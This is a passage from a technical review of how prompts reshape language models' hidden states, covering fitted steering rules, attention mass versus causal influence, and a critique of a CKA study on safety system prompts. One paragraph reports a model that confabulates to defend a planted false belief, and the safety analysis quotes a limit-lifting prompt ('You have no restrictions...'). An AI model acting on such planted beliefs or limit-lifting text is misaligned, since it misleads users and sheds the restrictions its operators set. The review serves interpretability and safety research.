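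The share of the squared change that a rule explains can be a poor guide to how much the rule matters for behaviour. Suppose a happy and a sad story have hidden states $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ under prompt A, and $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$ under prompt B. Adding $(10, 0)$ to both explains 99% of the squared change. The remaining 1% doubles the distance between the two stories' hidden states, which may be what lets the model name the emotion.

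To test behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model under prompt A, replaced the last input token's hidden state in one layer with the rule's prediction, and let the model continue. Translation alone often changed the answer, and each richer rule brought the answers closer to those for prompt B. The affine rule was the simplest rule that came close to reproducing the grouping of texts under prompt B, and the nonlinear network improved on it only slightly.

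In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one of the image models, prompt A asked whether there were people in a picture and prompt B asked how many. Translation turned "yes" into a number, usually the one that prompt B's own hidden state produced, but left "no" unchanged. When prompt A was instead "What is the capital of France?", translation replaced "Paris" with "two" for almost every picture, because the common vector conveyed that the answer should be a number but not which number. The affine rule gave "five" and "four" for pictures where prompt B's hidden state gave those answers.

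These experiments changed one token in one layer, while the rest of the run continued under prompt A. They also compared instructions with each other, not with a run that had no instruction. The fitted vector was only partly shared across texts. When the researchers applied rules fitted on the emotion stories to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers.

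#### A control with meaningless padding

Even a useless prompt can produce a large common shift, as Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking an identity. Starting from a basic instruction, they improved the labelling with either a soft prompt, a prefix or GEPA, a program that searches for a better text instruction. As a control, they lengthened the prompt with padding unrelated to the task.

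In layer 6, the average displacement accounted for 96% to 98% of the squared change with the three useful prompts and 95% with padding. In layer 18, it accounted for 57% to 68% with the useful prompts and 48% with padding. Padding made the labels worse, so a large common component is not evidence that a prompt does anything useful.

Adding the average displacement to the hidden state once, just before the answer, recovered about 2% of the gain from the prefix, as did adding a random vector of the same length. Adding the average displacement at every generated token recovered about 9%. Aleksandrov and colleagues then trained two kinds of correction to the last layer's hidden states under the basic instruction. One was a fixed vector, and the other was an affine function of the current hidden state. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and correct labels on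 a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model used | Written instruction (GEPA) | Soft prompt | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction only | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| The improved prompt itself | 0.678 | 0.777 | 0.805 |
| One trained vector in its place | 0.633 | 0.604 | 0.543 |
| An affine rule in its place | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.765 |

Replacing the soft prompt or the prefix with a single vector worked worse than replacing it with nothing, while the affine rule recovered most of their gains. Differences between the tasks help reconcile this with the results of Cheng and Kriegeskorte. Their two instructions contained different questions, and a constant vector can switch a model from one question to another. In the labelling experiment, all the prompts contained the same question, so the answer to each comment had to change, and a constant vector cannot supply that.

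A compromise between one fixed vector and a full affine rule is to keep one direction but let its strength vary. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting this way, as steering with a different strength at each token, and learns those strengths from the hidden states. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested a version of their rule in which the part that depends on the hidden state was limited to one direction. This version scored 0.677 in place of the prefix and 0.596 in place of the soft prompt, while the full rule, trained the same way, scored 0.741 and 0.746. One direction of varying strength was therefore not enough to match the full rule on this task, although their version lacks the gate that *Steer Like the LLM* applies to the strengths.

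The affine rule's success also supports the selection view. The rule receives only the hidden state under the basic instruction, so most of what the trained prompts brought out must already have been in that state. A linear classifier trained on those hidden states reached an F1 of 0.79, close to the scores with the soft prompt and the prefix, although the model's own answers scored only about 0.61. GEPA's instruction seems to have mostly improved the format of the model's answers. It raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62 when labels had to be in the right order, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 when order didn't matter.

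This task was easy for a linear rule, however. Even without an improved prompt, an affine rule in place of the model's last five layers scored 0.618, compared with 0.619 for the full model. The answers were also only a few tokens long. An instruction to write a proof or a story might need changes that no affine rule at a single layer can provide.

To settle the question, one could run a model on many texts with a written instruction, with padding of the same length, and with neither, and record every content token's hidden state in every layer. One could then remove the instruction and add either one vector per layer, the same for all tokens and texts, or a correction that depends on the hidden state. The vectors should be estimated on one collection of texts and tested on another, with answers of at least a few hundred tokens. If the constant vectors restored most of the instruction's effect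 on behaviour, and vectors estimated from padding did not, the shift view would be right about that instruction. If only the corrections that depend on the hidden state worked, the common shift would be a by-product.

### Does attention mass measure influence?

Attention mass, the mixing weight $\lambda$, only partly determines a prompt's effect. The shift in attention output is $\lambda(h_p - h_c)$, so it also depends on the difference between $h_p$ and $h_c$, and the effect of a given shift depends on how later layers process it. Researchers have used $\lambda$, the easiest part of the identity to record, to explain why models stop following instructions.

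Let $L$ be the log-odds of one answer against another, and let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to a token's residual stream, the vector that records how strongly each entry affects $L$. If the shift is small, one head changes the log-odds by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda\; g \cdot W_O\,(h_p - h_c)$$

Suppose $h_c = (1, 0)$ in two heads, and only the second entry affects the answer. In the first head, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $h_p = (1, 0.1)$, so the second entry changes by 0.09. In the other head, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $h_p = (0, 10)$, so it changes by 0.2. The head that gives the prompt 2% of its attention changes the answer more than twice as much as the head that gives it 90%.

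Prompt tokens with tiny value vectors only scale down the head's content output $h_c$. This hardly matters if $h_c$ was already close to zero, for example because the head would have attended to a sink without the prompt. If $h_c$ was large, the prompt can have a strong effect just by taking attention away from the content.

#### Mass and masking in Gemma

Aleksandrov and colleagues measured the attention that trained vectors received in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over the heads in each layer. A soft prompt of 20 vectors received at most 25.2% of the attention, in layer 7, and 2.1% in the last layer. A prefix of 500 vectors received 52.3% at first and 94.0% later, and between 90% and 95% while the model wrote its answer. With the prefix in place, the written instruction's share fell to 3.3%.

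The difference in length accounts for part of this contrast. The basic instruction and the comment together had about 158 tokens, so equal attention to every position would give 20 vectors 11% of the attention and 500 vectors 76%.

The two trained prompts received very different attention weights in the last layer, but the model depended on both. When the researchers blocked attention to either one, the share of comments with exactly the right labels fell back to its level without training. The soft prompt's 2.1% in the last layer is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Most of that influence had presumably entered the content tokens' hidden states in earlier layers, whereas the prefix can keep acting directly in every layer.

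Blocking attention to GEPA's written instruction lowered accuracy to slightly below that of the basic instruction. GEPA's instruction had about 1,850 tokens. In the three layers the researchers plotted, most of the attention to it went to the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, and little went to the detailed criteria for each label in between. The researchers blocked the instruction only as a whole, so their results don't show whether cutting the criteria would lower accuracy.

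#### Removing values and removing attention

A second experiment separates the effect of the attention a prefix takes from the effect of the values it adds. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained 500-vector prefixes for Qwen3-30B, a larger model from Alibaba, and then disabled them in the first six layers in two ways. Masking the keys reduces the prefix's share of attention, $\lambda$, to zero, so a head returns $h_c$. Setting the values to zero leaves that share in place, so a head returns $(1-\lambda)h_c$.

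The table compares two prefixes whose training differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. Without any prefix, the model had a perplexity of 6.97 and an F1 of 0.453.

| State of the first six layers | Perplexity, lower rate | Perplexity, higher rate | F1, lower rate | F1, higher rate |
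|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix intact | 34.0 | 275 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Values set to zero | 7.48 | 8.95 | 0.412 | 0.759 |
| Keys masked | 7.16 | 8.63 | 0.509 | 0.766 |

Zeroing the values removed nearly all the damage to ordinary text, even though the prefix positions could still draw attention away from that text. The damage therefore came mostly from what the early values added rather than from the lost attention. Masking the keys did slightly better than zeroing the values on every measure, which is consistent with the lost attention causing a small amount of additional damage.

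The two prefixes also had the same F1 but depended on different layers, so the final score doesn't show where a prompt acts. Without its first six layers, the prefix trained with the lower learning rate lost most or all of its gain, while the other kept most of its gain.

#### Weakly attended prompts that work

Prompts can also work well when the text attends little to them across the layers. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined trained vectors placed in front of the text at every layer of T5-Base. The model's encoder lets prompt and text attend to each other, but averaged over all heads and encoder layers, little attention passed between them in either direction. The ten prompt vectors attended mostly to each other, and the text attended mostly to structural tokens such as "sentence" and ":".

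Prompts of this type still score close to retraining the whole model. On six SuperGLUE tasks, they averaged 76.9% with T5-Base, compared with 77.9% for full retraining. With the larger T5-Large, they averaged 83.8%, compared with 83.6% for full retraining.

Liu, Liang and colleagues regard the weak interaction as a limitation. They instead use a single vector per layer, to which they add the average hidden state of the text. Every token attends strongly to this vector. With T5-Base, the method averaged 77.5%, slightly better than the weakly attended prompts, but it scored lower than they did on RTE (79.8% against 82.0%), one of the tasks for which the researchers plotted attention. The gain was larger in Llama-3.2-1B, from 61.1% to 67.5%. The new vector both contains different information and receives more attention, so these comparisons don't show which change helped.

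Attention can even be misleading about what information heads pass on. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false belief about a request's topic in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Attention to the word for the true topic rose to 2.0 to 3.4 times its usual level, but the heads involved wrote the false topic into the model's hidden states. Without the false belief, the stretch of input just before the answer accounted for only 6% to 8% of all attention to the true topic, but for most of the causal effect.

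$\lambda$ is still useful. If it is zero in every layer, the prompt has no influence through attention, and the second section's bound on the shift still applies. But a large $\lambda$ doesn't prove that the prompt has influence. A small $\lambda$ is only weak evidence against influence unless it stays small in every layer and the value vectors are of ordinary size.

Comparing several measures with the effect of blocking attention would settle the matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) used a suitable design to study how models in a group change each other's answers. It blocked a model's attention to another model's message, either only at the token that determines its answer or at every position after the message. The difference between the two effects measures the influence that intermediate tokens pass on.

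Blocking attention at every position removed 132% of the message's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 117% in Gemma-4-E4B, where deleting the message would remove 100%. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed 80%, because some of that model's layers don't use softmax attention and can carry information in other ways. The figures above 100% indicate that blocking attention can disturb a model in ways that deleting a message does not.

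For written instructions, one could record $\lambda$, the length of the shift, and the estimate of $\Delta L$ in every layer, then block attention to the instruction a few layers at a time. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocks prompt regions this way, in windows of five layers. The instructions should include some parts that probably matter and some that probably don't. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) found such a contrast in models that combine several kinds of input. Blocking attention between the inputs and the words that name which kind to rely on did serious harm, while doing the same for a general system prompt had almost no effect. If $\lambda$ predicted the loss of compliance about as well as $\Delta L$ did, researchers could keep using attention mass as a convenient measure of influence. If it did much worse, they would need to re-examine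 the evidence that diluted attention causes instruction drift.

### Do some instructions act more deeply than others?

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) report that instructions about character change far more layers than instructions about safety. They tested 17 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general questions under each of 20 system prompts. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with those from a run without a system prompt.

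Their measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states from the two runs, with one row per token, and let $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ be the same matrices after subtracting the average row from every row. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert \bar Y^{\top}\bar X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar X^{\top}\bar X\rVert_F\;\lVert \bar Y^{\top}\bar Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both runs, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Usama and Chang count a layer as altered if its CKA, averaged over the questions, is below 0.95. The table gives the average share of altered layers in the 14 smaller models.

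| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

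The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and persona prompts 13.8. Persona prompts also altered more layers than safety prompts in the largest models, with 81.5% versus 9.1% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 33.0% versus 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

The threshold of 0.95 is well outside ordinary measurement noise. In a check with identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the threshold about 16 standard deviations below the average. (The paper gives 300.)

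The safety prompts did detectably change the models' hidden states. Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier to identify the kind of prompt from the difference between the hidden states with and without it. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% in every layer, compared with 21% expected by chance. They conclude that a model encodes a safety instruction throughout its layers but hardly reorganises its computation in response. They think this explains why safety instructions in system prompts are unreliable, and they recommend intervening on the layers that such prompts leave unchanged.

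#### What CKA cannot see

The same two results would also follow if safety prompts shifted all tokens by a common vector. CKA subtracts the average over tokens before comparing representations, so adding the same vector to every token leaves CKA at exactly 1, however long the vector is. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this subtraction as a way to remove the influence of mean offsets. The classifier used uncentred differences, so it could easily detect a common vector.

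The weighted average shows how much CKA can miss. Suppose that in a first-layer head, every content token has the same mixing weight and the same prompt output. The prompt changes the head's outputs from $H_c$ to

$$Y = (1-\lambda)\,H_c + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}h_p^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the last term adds $\lambda h_p$ to every row. Subtracting the average row removes that term and leaves $\bar Y = (1-\lambda)\bar H_c$. The factor $1-\lambda$ then cancels in the CKA formula. CKA is exactly 1 for any $\lambda$ below 1, even if the prompt has taken 99% of the attention.

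In a real model, mixing weights and prompt outputs vary between tokens and heads, and the residual stream adds the block's output to what was there before, so CKA does fall. But it falls only because of the variation. Let $d_i$ be the change in token $i$'s hidden state and $\bar d$ the average change over $n$ tokens. The total squared change splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2 = n\,\lVert\bar d\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d\rVert^2$$

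CKA is blind to the first part, and persona prompts may differ from safety prompts mainly in the second. Writing in the voice of a Shakespearean actor affects some words much more than others, while an instruction to be careful might affect all of them alike. (This average runs over the tokens of one text. The common shift in the experiments by Cheng and Kriegeskorte was an average over many texts at one token.)

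The averages that CKA ignores can carry important information. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) subtracted each language's average from a multilingual model's sentence vectors. A classifier then became much worse at identifying the language, so the averages had contained much of that information.

Usama and Chang also measured cosine similarity between the hidden states. This measures the angle between vectors, so it can register a common shift if the vectors aren't centred first. It had almost no correlation with CKA (0.03), and they treat it as a negative control because it doesn't capture relations between tokens. A large common component would also produce this disagreement, but it could have other causes, such as a few very large entries that dominate the angle.

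The 97.8% accuracy also calls for some caution because the data came from only 19 prompts, with 100 questions each. If the researchers split the samples into training and test sets at random, every prompt appeared in the training set, and the classifier could have succeeded by recognising individual prompts, without any general representation of "safety".

#### Restrictive and permissive instructions

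One of the four prompts in the safety group was permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang compared its CKA values, layer by layer, with those of the three restrictive prompts. The correlation averaged 0.997 over the 14 smaller models, and they conclude that the two kinds of instruction use nearly identical pathways.

CKA measures how far a prompt moves the hidden states from the baseline, and opposite movements can give the same value. Take four tokens with hidden states $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. One prompt adds 0.5 to the second entry of the first two tokens and subtracts 0.5 from that of the last two, while another prompt does the reverse. CKA with the baseline is 0.97 for both. The paper's theorem also shows that CKA doesn't respond to a small change $E$ at first order, and the second-order terms are the same for $E$ and $-E$.

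Layer profiles can correlate even when the changes differ in size. Values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 in three layers correlate perfectly with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Here both profiles stayed near 1, so the changes that CKA can detect were probably similar in size, but their directions remain unknown. The cosine between the two average changes in each layer would be more informative.

#### What the patching shows

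To test whether the altered layers affect behaviour, Usama and Chang replaced hidden states in the five most altered layers with those from the run without a system prompt. They did the same with the five least altered layers. For ten programming requests, they measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code. Replacing the most altered layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, this changed the fraction by more than 0.42, while replacing the least altered layers changed it by less than 0.03.

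This is good evidence that the layers CKA identifies matter for the format of code. It is also some evidence against a strong hidden effect in the other layers, because the replacement removed any common shift there too. But later layers can attend to the system prompt again and restore what a replacement in an early layer removed. The test also didn't measure refusal or caution, so it can't show whether safety prompts work through a common shift.

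The choice of questions also weakens the conclusion about safety. A persona prompt applies to every answer, but an instruction to refuse certain requests applies only when someone makes such a request. The 100 questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A good safety instruction should change very little on harmless questions like these, so a low score is compatible with an instruction that works as intended.

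Across the 17 models, the share of altered layers correlated with how much the answers varied between prompts (0.76). This correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that a safety instruction has little effect within a given model.

A decisive experiment would test each instruction on requests to which it applies and requests to which it doesn't, with padding of the same length as a control. In every layer, it would split the change in the hidden states into the average over tokens and the remainder, then add each part separately to a run without the instruction. The outcome measure should fit the instruction, for example the rate of correct refusals for a safety prompt or a rating of style for a persona. If neither part restored refusals until the last few layers, Usama and Chang would be right that safety prompts act late and weakly. If the average restored them from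 the middle layers onwards, safety prompts would act as deeply as persona prompts do, but through a change that CKA subtracts before comparing hidden states.
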